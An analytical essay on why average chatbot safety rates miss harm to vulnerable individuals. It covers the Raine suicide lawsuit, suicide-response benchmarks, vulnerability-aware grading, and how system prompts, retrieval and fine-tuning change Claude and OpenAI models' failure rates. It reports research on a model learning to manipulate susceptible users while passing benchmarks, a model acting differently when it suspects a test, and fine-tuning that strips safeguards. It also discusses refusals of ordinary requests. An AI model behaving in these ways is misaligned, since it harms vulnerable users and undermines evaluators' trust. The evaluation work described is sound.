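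The lawsuit is still pending. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against the company, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among them. The group had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), which describes the case of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that talking to ChatGPT had convinced his son that a character like his was bound to suffer.

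### A low average and a user already flagged

With no other information about a user, 0.15% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that they are showing explicit signs of suicidal planning this week. That estimate no longer applies once the company's own systems have flagged the user hundreds of times. If the moderation scores were true probabilities, the 23 messages that scored above 90% would be enough to reject it. The chance that all 23 were false alarms could be no higher than the chance that any particular one was, which is under 10%.

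Raine should therefore be compared with people who had hundreds of flagged messages, and OpenAI has published no rate of bad replies for that group. At the hypothetical rate of 99% good replies, someone who received 377 replies about self-harm would have a 98% chance of getting at least one bad one. A low average rate across all ChatGPT messages is compatible with almost any level of risk for these people, because they send such a small share of the messages.

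The October 2025 figures could not measure Raine's risk because they cover a model released after his death. The 65% reduction compares two versions of GPT-5.

In OpenAI's favour, a flag for suicidal intent is a poor predictor of suicide. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2021, or about 14,000 a week. Even if all of those who died in a given week had been among the 1.2 million ChatGPT users showing explicit signs, about 99% of that group would have survived the week. OpenAI could not have known from the flags alone that Raine would die. But a company doesn't need to predict a death to see that a 16-year-old needs help from another person, and after so many flags the risk of a false alarm was a weak reason not to intervene.

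OpenAI has since added a feature that can connect a user at risk with someone they trust. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that a person in crisis may find it difficult to set up. The feature protects only users who have found it and named a contact, and someone who is hiding a crisis from everyone may be less likely to do that than the average user.

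### Group statistics in court

Courts face the same difficulty whenever an expert who studies groups testifies in a lawsuit about one person. David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin called it the "group to individual" problem in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (2014).

American courts distinguish between general causation, which is whether a product can cause a type of harm at all, and specific causation, which is whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. Researchers can answer the first question by studying groups. On the second, the plaintiff in a civil case has to show that the probability that the product caused the harm is above one half.

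When the only evidence is statistical, some courts use a rule based on relative risk, RR, which is the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. The share of harm among exposed people that the exposure accounts for is

(RR − 1) / RR.

This fraction exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2. In the *Daubert* litigation over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, a federal appeals court applying California law in 1995 required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among comparable users by 50%, only a third of their suicides would be attributable to it under the formula, and a family with no other evidence would lose under that standard.

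The formula can mislead when a product helps some people and harms others. Suppose 20 of 10,000 people in crisis would die without a chatbot. With it, 8 of those 20 survive, but 3 other people die who would otherwise have lived. Deaths fall to 15 and the relative risk is 0.75, so the chatbot saves lives on average. But it still caused 3 of the 15 deaths, or a fifth, and the families of those three people would be right to blame it.

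Transcripts can help distinguish those families from the other twelve. Both sides in *Raine* rely on them in a dispute that no average could settle. The parents point to particular replies, and OpenAI points to ChatGPT's directions to seek help and to Raine's earlier history.

Averages matter more to other parts of the case, such as the parents' claim that ChatGPT's design was defective. Under California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), one test of a design is whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and evidence about millions of users is relevant to that. Coordinating the cases also suits such questions. The court found that the cases share questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs. But causation still has to be examined person by person.

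The law can also require more care from defendants who know that someone is unusually vulnerable. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), an English case, a metal chip blinded a garage worker who had only one good eye. Employers did not usually provide goggles for that work. The House of Lords held that his employer, which knew about his eyesight, should have considered how much worse an eye injury would be for him. An English decision doesn't bind a Californian court, but the same reasoning applies to a user whom a company's own systems have flagged.

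### The state attorneys general

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight October suits as separate but coordinated, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. The harms they list include encouragement of suicide and violence, reinforcement of delusions, and dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing a flattering, human-sounding chatbot to make users dependent on it.

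According to Bernard and Hendrix, OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

Population figures are more useful when a state claims that a company misled the public than in a wrongful-death case. The state's claim concerns what the company told everybody, so it doesn't necessarily have to prove what caused any one death. A low harm rate could support OpenAI's statements about safety. It would support a promise to parents less strongly if the rate covered adults and teenagers together, or if the company knew the product was much less safe for a particular group.

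### Newer tests

OpenAI's models have changed considerably since GPT-4o. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested long conversations by having another model play a user in distress. The simulated user responds to what Astra writes, so the conversation can drift in ways a fixed script can't. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, showed no statistically significant change from their predecessors, so a user's protection may depend on which model answers.

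OpenAI scores these tests by the share of the model's messages that are safe. The share of conversations containing an unsafe message could vary widely for the same score. If 98% of messages were safe in conversations with 20 replies, the unsafe ones might all fall in 2% of the conversations. If failures were independent, about a third of conversations might contain at least one. The simulated users are also deliberately difficult, so the scores don't measure how often the model fails in real use.

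OpenAI now also has a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations and is meant to detect danger that no single message reveals. Astra improved on all the test sets for such cases, which cover self-harm and violence. The Raines describe a different failure, in which OpenAI's systems detected explicit warnings but nothing stopped their son's decline.

In OpenAI's tests for users under 18, Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance. The tests were run with OpenAI's protections for teenagers switched on. In ordinary use, those protections apply only when the company knows or predicts that a user is under 18. A 16-year-old misclassified as an adult doesn't get them, and the scores don't account for how likely that is.

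Outside researchers have also found progress. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), leading models now encourage suicide or reinforce delusions far less often than earlier ones. But most would still help with tasks such as writing farewell notes or suicide-themed fiction when the user's distress should be apparent. Increasingly, the same reply both urges the person to seek support and supplies the harmful material, so a grader that checks only for a helpline number would pass it.

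The company Mpathic tested six major AI models on 300 role plays about suicide, which were designed by clinicians and ran 10 to 15 turns each, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when the risk was indirect or built up slowly.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October 2026, reported on research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured that gap. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, then revised a list of what a good reply to each should do. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%.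 Reference replies edited by clinicians met 98.7%.

The study's best-known figure is that models missed at least one step towards help that a clinician had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service, in 35.3% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. The figure is easy to misread because the model still offered some route to human help in most of the conversations with a missed step. It offered none in the final reply in 18% of them, and none at any point in 5.5%. These are about 6% and 2% of all the conversations in which the model fully recognised the crisis.

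The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. A production rate that counts unsafe replies would miss most failures to calm the situation, because a reply can contain nothing dangerous and still be useless to the person reading it.

Rein and colleagues found lower scores in conversations with several user messages than in those with one (68.5% against 74.2%), though nearly all the longer ones had just three user messages. They also collected 20 adversarial conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and 18 contained a violation. All 20 used one small Google model, and the testers were trying to make it fail, so an ordinary user should not expect a 90% violation rate. The 25 models ran with a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant, without the safeguards that a company adds to its own product.

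### Help as well as harm

Many people in distress find chatbots useful, and a policy based only on failures would take that help away from them. A chatbot is available at any hour and costs little or nothing, and people can use it without facing a shocked listener. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can give people a supportive space to work through their feelings and guide them towards friends, family or a professional.

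Some studies have found benefits from chatbots. In a 2025 trial in *NEJM AI*, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with mental-health symptoms to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in the Therabot group. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts.

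Neither result applies easily to ChatGPT. Staff monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in. The Replika survey relied on students' accounts of their own experience, had no comparison group, and couldn't include anyone who had died, because it surveyed current users.

The possible benefits make it harder to judge the Raines' complaint about the end of outright refusals. A chatbot that refused every conversation about suicide would almost never give dangerous advice on it. But Rein and colleagues argue against refusal because a person in crisis needs a supportive reply, and they cite evidence that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. The two positions are partly compatible, since a chatbot could decline to discuss methods and still talk about everything else, but it is difficult to make a chatbot do this consistently through months of conversation.

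*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (NPR, 2026) reports the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If ChatGPT had refused to discuss them, she might have turned to one of these people, or she might have told no one.

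## The same advice judged for users with different vulnerabilities

A chatbot's reply can also harm someone who shows no sign of crisis, because advice that is sound for most people may be dangerous for a few. A grader who sees only the question and the reply cannot tell whether the user is one of those few. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by scoring the same replies with and without a description of the person asking.

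### One set of replies, scored twice

The researchers collected Reddit posts asking for advice about health or money and had a model remove the personal details and turn the posts into short questions, such as how to tell when drinking has become a problem. They kept 48 questions on eight themes, including debt, house buying and dieting. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each one.

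People with postgraduate degrees, who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice, then wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile lists 14 facts, including age, income, debt, health and family situation. A highly vulnerable client has several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and few friends. The study used 72 of these profiles, three for each combination of vulnerability level and theme.

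OpenAI's o3 model judged the replies. It estimated how likely and severe any harm would be and how well each reply's warnings protected the user, then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored each reply once for an unspecified user and once for a user with a given profile. The chatbots never saw the profiles, so only the information given to the judge changed.

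| Topic and chatbot | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

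For highly vulnerable users, the score dropped from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") in every row. Scores for users with low vulnerability were about the same as the blind score or up to 0.7 points higher.

The blind score could still be correct as an average over all users. Its mean across the six rows is 4.9, compared with 5.4 for users with low vulnerability and 3.0 for those with high vulnerability. If a fifth of users were highly vulnerable and the rest had low vulnerability, the average for all users would also be 4.9, but the blind score would be about two points too high for the highly vulnerable users.

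### Dieting advice for two people

One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommended eating a little less, walking more, weighing in weekly and measuring the waist regularly, with smaller portions if the weight stopped falling. This is ordinary, cheap advice for a healthy adult who is overweight. The judge gave it a score of 5 when it was not shown a user profile.

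One of the profiles describes a 17-year-old in Detroit who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. Kempermann and colleagues explain that weighing, measuring and restricting food could trigger a relapse in her. The reply does tell people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only after all the instructions. The score falls to 2 or 3 when the grader sees a profile like hers. Nothing in the question distinguishes her from the healthy adult, so a grader without the profile would probably pass the reply every time.

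### How far to trust the judge

The dieting example is persuasive, but the two-point average drop depends on a judge that nobody checked against human experts. The researchers trust the drop's direction more than its exact size, and point out that it appeared for all three chatbots and both topics. But the same judge followed the same instructions in all six cases, which makes that consistency weaker evidence than it seems.

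Those instructions may account for part of the drop. When the judge saw a profile, its prompt allowed it to score advice one point lower than its rules implied for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users with low vulnerability. The prompt without profiles had no such allowance. If the judge always used it, the allowance would account for about half of the drop for highly vulnerable users and the whole gain for users with low vulnerability. The judge also had to assess whether a reply's safeguards suited the particular user, which is a hard standard for a chatbot to meet without information about that user.

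The choice of questions probably widened the gap too. The researchers told the model that wrote them to favour questions whose safest answer depends heavily on a person's circumstances, which isn't true of most questions people ask a chatbot.

The study's other worked example suggests that the judge can be too harsh. A single father earns $18,000 a year from gig work, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the reply tells him to put the money in a savings account, which earns about 4% while his debt costs more than 20%. But the reply recommends the account only while he decides, and its next step includes paying off high-interest debt. At those rates, a month's delay would cost him about $47, even if the inheritance could clear the whole debt. The reply does list an emergency fund ahead of the debt and mention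 investments he is unlikely to know, but a score of 2 or 3 still seems low.

The clients are also hypothetical, and three per level and theme are not a sample of real users. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how many people are highly vulnerable, or how often they follow such advice and come to harm, and a score of 3 out of 7 is not a harm rate.

### When users describe themselves

Real users often mention their circumstances, which might remove the problem. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question, so the chatbots could adapt their replies. For example, a user might mention an income, a mortgage and two children before asking whether to pay off debt or invest.

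The researchers added the facts in two orders. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the facts by their importance for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The order made no significant difference. The two groups' top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

When users disclosed five facts in the professionals' order, the gap between the blind and informed scores for highly vulnerable users shrank but did not close. It fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from just over 2 points to 1.3–1.4 in health. The researchers call the effect of disclosure minimal, which understates the change in finance, where the gap fell by half or more. The remaining gap in finance is also smaller than the one point that the judge's instructions allow, so it could be an artefact, but the larger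 gap in health is harder to explain that way.

The survey probably overstates how much vulnerable people disclose. In it, ordinary users said whether they would mention their "health status", and someone may readily mention a bad back but not a recent eating disorder. It is also not always clear which facts a chatbot needs. The ten professionals largely agreed about what mattered for debt (0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1) but hardly agreed about what mattered for drinking and other risky habits (0.15).

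### Models that know the user

Another way to test this is to give the model the user's profile and check whether its responses change. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark that pairs 157 profiles describing medical conditions or criminal records with 1,507 requests that are harmless from most people but risky from the person described. In one example, a user with alcohol use disorder asks a shopping agent to order beer. A conventional test would pass almost any model that fulfilled these requests.

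The 18 models refused only 18.6% of these requests on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 63.8%. In and colleagues also asked 15 of the models to list, before answering, what they should avoid telling the user. That raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 83.5%, but four of the other models became less safe. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

U-SafeBench counts only a refusal as safe, so a model that helped and added a suitable warning could fail. Models that refuse too much also score well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 30% of similar requests that were harmless for the people making them. A refusal can also leave a vulnerable person without support, as Rein and colleagues argued about suicide.

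Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, measured the quality of models' advice with PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships, drawn from Reddit posts and synthetic examples. Six models answered each question with and without ten facts about the user, including age, job, mental health and history of self-harm. The facts raised the average score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Part of that rise comes from the scoring method, because one of the three criteria is how well the advice fits the user, and a model can hardly tailor advice to someone it knows nothing about.

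### Conversations that feed an illness

These tests mostly score single replies, but a reply that is harmless once may do damage when a chatbot repeats it. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a model play 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission to do something risky. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

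According to the researchers, this happens because ordinary support can strengthen the habits that keep an illness going. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks a chatbot whether something they touched was contaminated. The chatbot's reassurance makes them feel better for a while, so they learn to ask again. Most people could hear the same reassurance without harm.

On average, risk was highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Risk also depended on what the user wanted: users with obsessive-compulsive disorder faced more of it when they sought emotional dependence or help with a risky plan. Risk tended to grow as conversations went on, fastest for users with mania or psychosis.

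How much the chatbots differed also depended on the user. Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like the other models towards users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far worse towards users with mania. A clinic that picked a chatbot by its average score could choose the wrong one for its patients.

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly than Kempermann and colleagues did. Scores from two judge models correlated at 0.9, and the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, reports substantial agreement with clinicians. Comparisons between specific pairings of user type and chatbot are less certain because each pairing was tested in three conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result is also harder to interpret, because it was rated the safest chatbot and also played all the users.

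The Oxford researchers warn against using the results to estimate how often such conversations occur in ordinary use, because they deliberately made the simulated users difficult. In one experiment, they replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, and the later exchanges became safer.

### Harm aimed at the susceptible

The first study in *Safe for Whom?* kept the reply the same and varied the reader. A year earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that a model can also learn to give worse replies to the people most likely to accept them.

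Researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to earn approval from simulated users who confided in it as they might in a therapist. Some users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging it, while others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else.

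With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model and the original showed no difference on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, presumably because the test prompts lacked the cues that trigger the bad behaviour. In other runs, mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. The researchers warn against relying blindly on population-level benchmark statistics to catch this problem.

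A random sample of the model's own conversations would do better than such a benchmark. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who read 149 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible user. In a product that people use mostly for other things, the tester would need to read far more conversations or look specifically at those of vulnerable users.

The experiment shows how training on approval can concentrate harm on a small group without anyone intending it. But its users were simulated, and it doesn't show that any company's chatbot has learned to do this.

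### Should the chatbot know more about you?

Giving the judge a profile doesn't compromise anyone's privacy, because the people in the profiles are invented. A developer can test a model on hundreds of invented vulnerable clients without collecting any data about real ones, and this is mainly what Kempermann and colleagues recommend. Giving the chatbot a profile of its actual user is a different proposal, with larger benefits and drawbacks.

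The benefits are fairly well supported. Besides the gains in PENGUIN, *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of advice to students, reports higher average safety scores for all six models it compared when they received a profile of the student. But the facts that help are often the ones people most want to keep private, such as debts, diagnoses and past self-harm. A database of them would be valuable to an insurer, employer or blackmailer.

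Asking users about their circumstances when they seek advice is less intrusive than keeping a file on them. Users can see what they are revealing and can decline to answer, and the company doesn't have to keep the answers. Wu and colleagues built a system that picks the most useful questions to ask and stops when it has enough information to answer safely. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%. This approach is weaker for people who are hiding something, since they may well decline to answer.

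A chatbot could instead work out the user's circumstances from earlier chats, as In and colleagues suggest, or from other data on their phone. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach on fragments of app records from 100 invented people, and even a leading model was inconsistent. So a user could give up a great deal of privacy and still get advice meant for the average person.

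More context about a user can also make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless memories of a user made five models more likely to comply with harmful requests, because the memories made the requests seem innocent. This is compatible with the results from PENGUIN and *CASTLE*, since knowing the user can improve a model's advice and still weaken its refusals.

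Tailoring advice to the user also risks profiling. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) found that GPT-3.5's safety and its accuracy on knowledge and maths questions both varied with the user's stated identity. A person who discloses something to get safer advice might therefore get worse help with unrelated work. U-SafeBench deliberately treats users differently. It requires a model to refuse someone with an arson conviction who asks how to light a fire quickly, although most people with that record who ask presumably have a harmless reason, such as keeping warm or camping.

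In and colleagues also treat a request for margarita ingredients as one to refuse if the user has depression. Drinking may well make depression worse, but adults are entitled to buy cocktails, and a shop assistant who refused to sell someone a cocktail because they had depression would cause outrage. Such refusals could also teach people to stop telling chatbots about their depression, even in conversations where that information matters much more.

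A model can get some of the benefit of a user profile without having one. The dieting reply could have opened with its warning about eating disorders, or asked about them before giving instructions, and other users would have had one more sentence to read. This works when the question suggests the danger, as a question about losing weight does. It works less well when the danger depends on something unusual about the user, because a reply that opened with a warning for every possible vulnerability would be too long to read.

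## One model in two products: Claude Fable 5.1 on the API and in the Claude app

A company can instruct a chatbot, in the system prompt, to open with a warning or ask about a user's circumstances. Such instructions can change a harm rate more than switching models does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, provides a clear example because the company ran the same safety tests on the model in two configurations.

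The testers used the API with no system prompt in one configuration and added a near-final version of the Claude app's system prompt in the other. Both configurations used the same model, and Anthropic left out its additional production safeguards, such as live monitoring, from both. Any difference between the two columns below comes from the system prompt or from chance.

| Test (share of acceptable results) | API, no system prompt | Claude app |
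|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single replies | 99.30% (±0.34) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversations | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety, single replies | 99.90% (±0.15) | 99.98% (±0.05) |
| Child safety, whole conversations | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Disordered eating, single replies | 95.69% (±0.96) | 99.43% (±0.36) |
| Election integrity, whole conversations | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |
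| All 16 policy areas, single replies | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) |

With the app's prompt, the failure rate in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell from 40% to 6%. In single replies about disordered eating, it fell from 4.3% to 0.6%. The prompt made no measurable difference to conversations about elections. The model refused 0.45% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm in the app and none on the API, so the prompt made it only slightly less useful.

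The margins of error for conversations are wide because those tests are small. If they are the usual 95% margins, ±14 points around 60% implies about 50 conversations. The gap between 60% on the API and 94% in the app is too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between models are much less certain. Anthropic's five API scores for recent Claude models run from 54% to 69%, and the lowest two, 54% and 58%, belong to one model released under two names (Mythos 5 and Fable 5). In the app, scores run from 90% to 100%. On this test, a company would gain more from a good system prompt than from choosing carefully among these models.

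The configuration can also change which model looks safer. Across all 16 policy areas, Opus 5 gave acceptable single replies more often than Fable 5.1 on the API (96.3% against 94.7%) but less often in the app (98.5% against 99.5%). The tests are large enough that neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

Part of Fable 5.1's shortfall on the API depends on what counts as harm. Most of the shortfall comes from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case, it refused to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's grading is deliberately conservative and treats many such replies as failures, even when they discourage drug use. A needle exchange might want its chatbot to give that safety advice, so a reply graded as a failure could be appropriate in some deployments.

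### Why whole conversations fail more often

On the API, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm but behaved appropriately in only 60% of conversations. Some of the difference arises because a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. But if each reply had a 99.3% chance of being safe and failures were independent, a conversation with ten replies would pass 93% of the time, and it would need 73 replies for the pass rate to fall to 60%.

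The conversations are also harder. Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user and tries to steer the conversation gradually towards a harmful outcome. Reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, faults that a test of single messages cannot detect.

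Anthropic also grades single messages and conversations differently. For single messages, it checks whether the reply helped with the requested harm. For conversations, it uses a separate rubric for each risk area, and it warns against comparing scores across areas. A conversation about self-harm can fail without containing dangerous instructions. In some replies, the model acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help, while still discouraging self-harm and pointing the user towards human support. Anthropic considers these statements undesirable whatever else the reply says.

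Before launch, Anthropic added an instruction to the app's system prompt that steers Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user does. Anthropic reports that this partly fixed the problem. The app's 94% may slightly overstate its performance, because Anthropic wrote the instruction in response to failures in its own tests. The instruction would help less in conversations that go wrong in ways the testers had not seen.

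The child safety tests mostly concern the sexual abuse and exploitation of children, including supposedly academic questions about grooming. They don't measure how well the model treats a child who is using it, and the Claude app is for adults only. A company building a homework helper for 12-year-olds would therefore learn little about its own users from the app's 100% score. The ±6 margin on the API score implies about 140 conversations, and by the rule of three, a perfect result in that many conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%.

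Anthropic gives no conversation score for disordered eating. Its reviewers report that when users described restricting their food, the model tended to calculate calories, usually to persuade them to eat more. It did this less in the app, where the system prompt includes an instruction to avoid precise diet figures if a conversation shows signs of disordered eating. The instruction would not protect the 17-year-old in Kempermann and colleagues' dieting example, because her question showed no such signs.

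### Applying the scores to another company's product

Like OpenAI's hard-test scores, these are not production rates. To estimate one, a company would also need to know how much of its real traffic resembles the test.

Suppose a travel-booking assistant and a student counselling service both use Fable 5.1 without a system prompt. Suppose also that conversations like those in the suicide and self-harm test make up 1 in 10,000 of the travel company's conversations and 1 in 20 of the counselling service's. At a 40% failure rate, the travel company would have 4 failures per 100,000 conversations and the counselling service 2,000. If the counselling service lowered its failure rate to the app's 6%, it would have 300, still 75 times as many as the travel company. These figures are probably too high, since most people in distress don't deliberately steer a chatbot towards harm.

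Few companies would release a product with no system prompt, but Anthropic tests its models that way to get a clearer view of the underlying model. Most products have their own prompt, and the resulting failure rate need not fall between the rates in the two columns. A companion app might instruct the model to stay in character as a devoted partner, which could push the failure rate above 40%. Fable 5.1 may be fairly open to bad instructions. Anthropic found that it followed system prompt instructions to state falsehoods more often than recent Claude models did, when it judged the falsehoods to be low-harm.

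Anthropic leaves part of the safety work to deployers. It encourages API developers to add safeguards to their system prompts, and to use protections comparable to the app's wherever users may be in distress. Its usage policy requires organisations that serve minors to take further measures. Anthropic also applies some of its own safeguards to API traffic, and these reduced some of the failures. The results in the API column may therefore be worse than a deployer would get, even without adding any safeguards.

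An upgraded model, Fable 5.2, followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are still one underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. In most Claude products, a request that triggers these safeguards goes to a less capable model, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, API customers must configure this fallback themselves. A company that upgrades cannot assume that the 5.1 scores apply to the new model, with or without its own system prompt.

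Newer models also give more reason to doubt that test scores describe ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for the 5.2 models, in which the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These transcripts come from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, separate from the self-harm tests. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

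### What else a deployer changes

Many companies connect a model to their own documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the user's question. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval. It found that retrieval can make models less safe, and that even a safe model given safe documents sometimes produced unsafe answers.

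To separate the possible causes, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with Wikipedia articles that included the answer, with articles on the same subject that didn't include it, and with unrelated articles. The table shows how often each model answered the harmful questions correctly, so lower figures are better.

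| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject, no answer | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model answered far more of the harmful questions when the documents contained the answer. These were ordinary encyclopaedia articles, and no attacker had planted anything in them. A chemical supplier's technical library might contain much more dangerous detail. Unrelated articles brought the rates close to zero, so the longer input does not explain the increase. Some of those low rates probably come from models failing to find an answer rather than refusing to give one.

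The study only partly supports An and colleagues' finding about safe documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automated judges assess whether the replies were harmful. Articles on the same subject raised the share of harmful replies for Qwen and, slightly, for Phi, but not for the other three models. Qwen was the third safest model without documents and the least safe with relevant ones, so a company that chose a model by its score without retrieval could choose badly. The researchers tested no commercial models, because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much retrieval would change Fable 5.1's rates.

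Fine-tuning, where a company trains a model further on its own examples, can also weaken safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to break its safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no harmful content also weakened them, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is very old now, and the effect may be smaller in current models. But a developer's system card describes the model before any deployer has fine-tuned it.

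Giving a model tools may also change its behavior. With the tools and system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests, such as requests for help with malware. Opus 5 refused 83.6%, although it had scored higher than Fable 5.1 on single replies through the API. The coding test covers only cybersecurity, so the difference in subject may explain part of this reversal.

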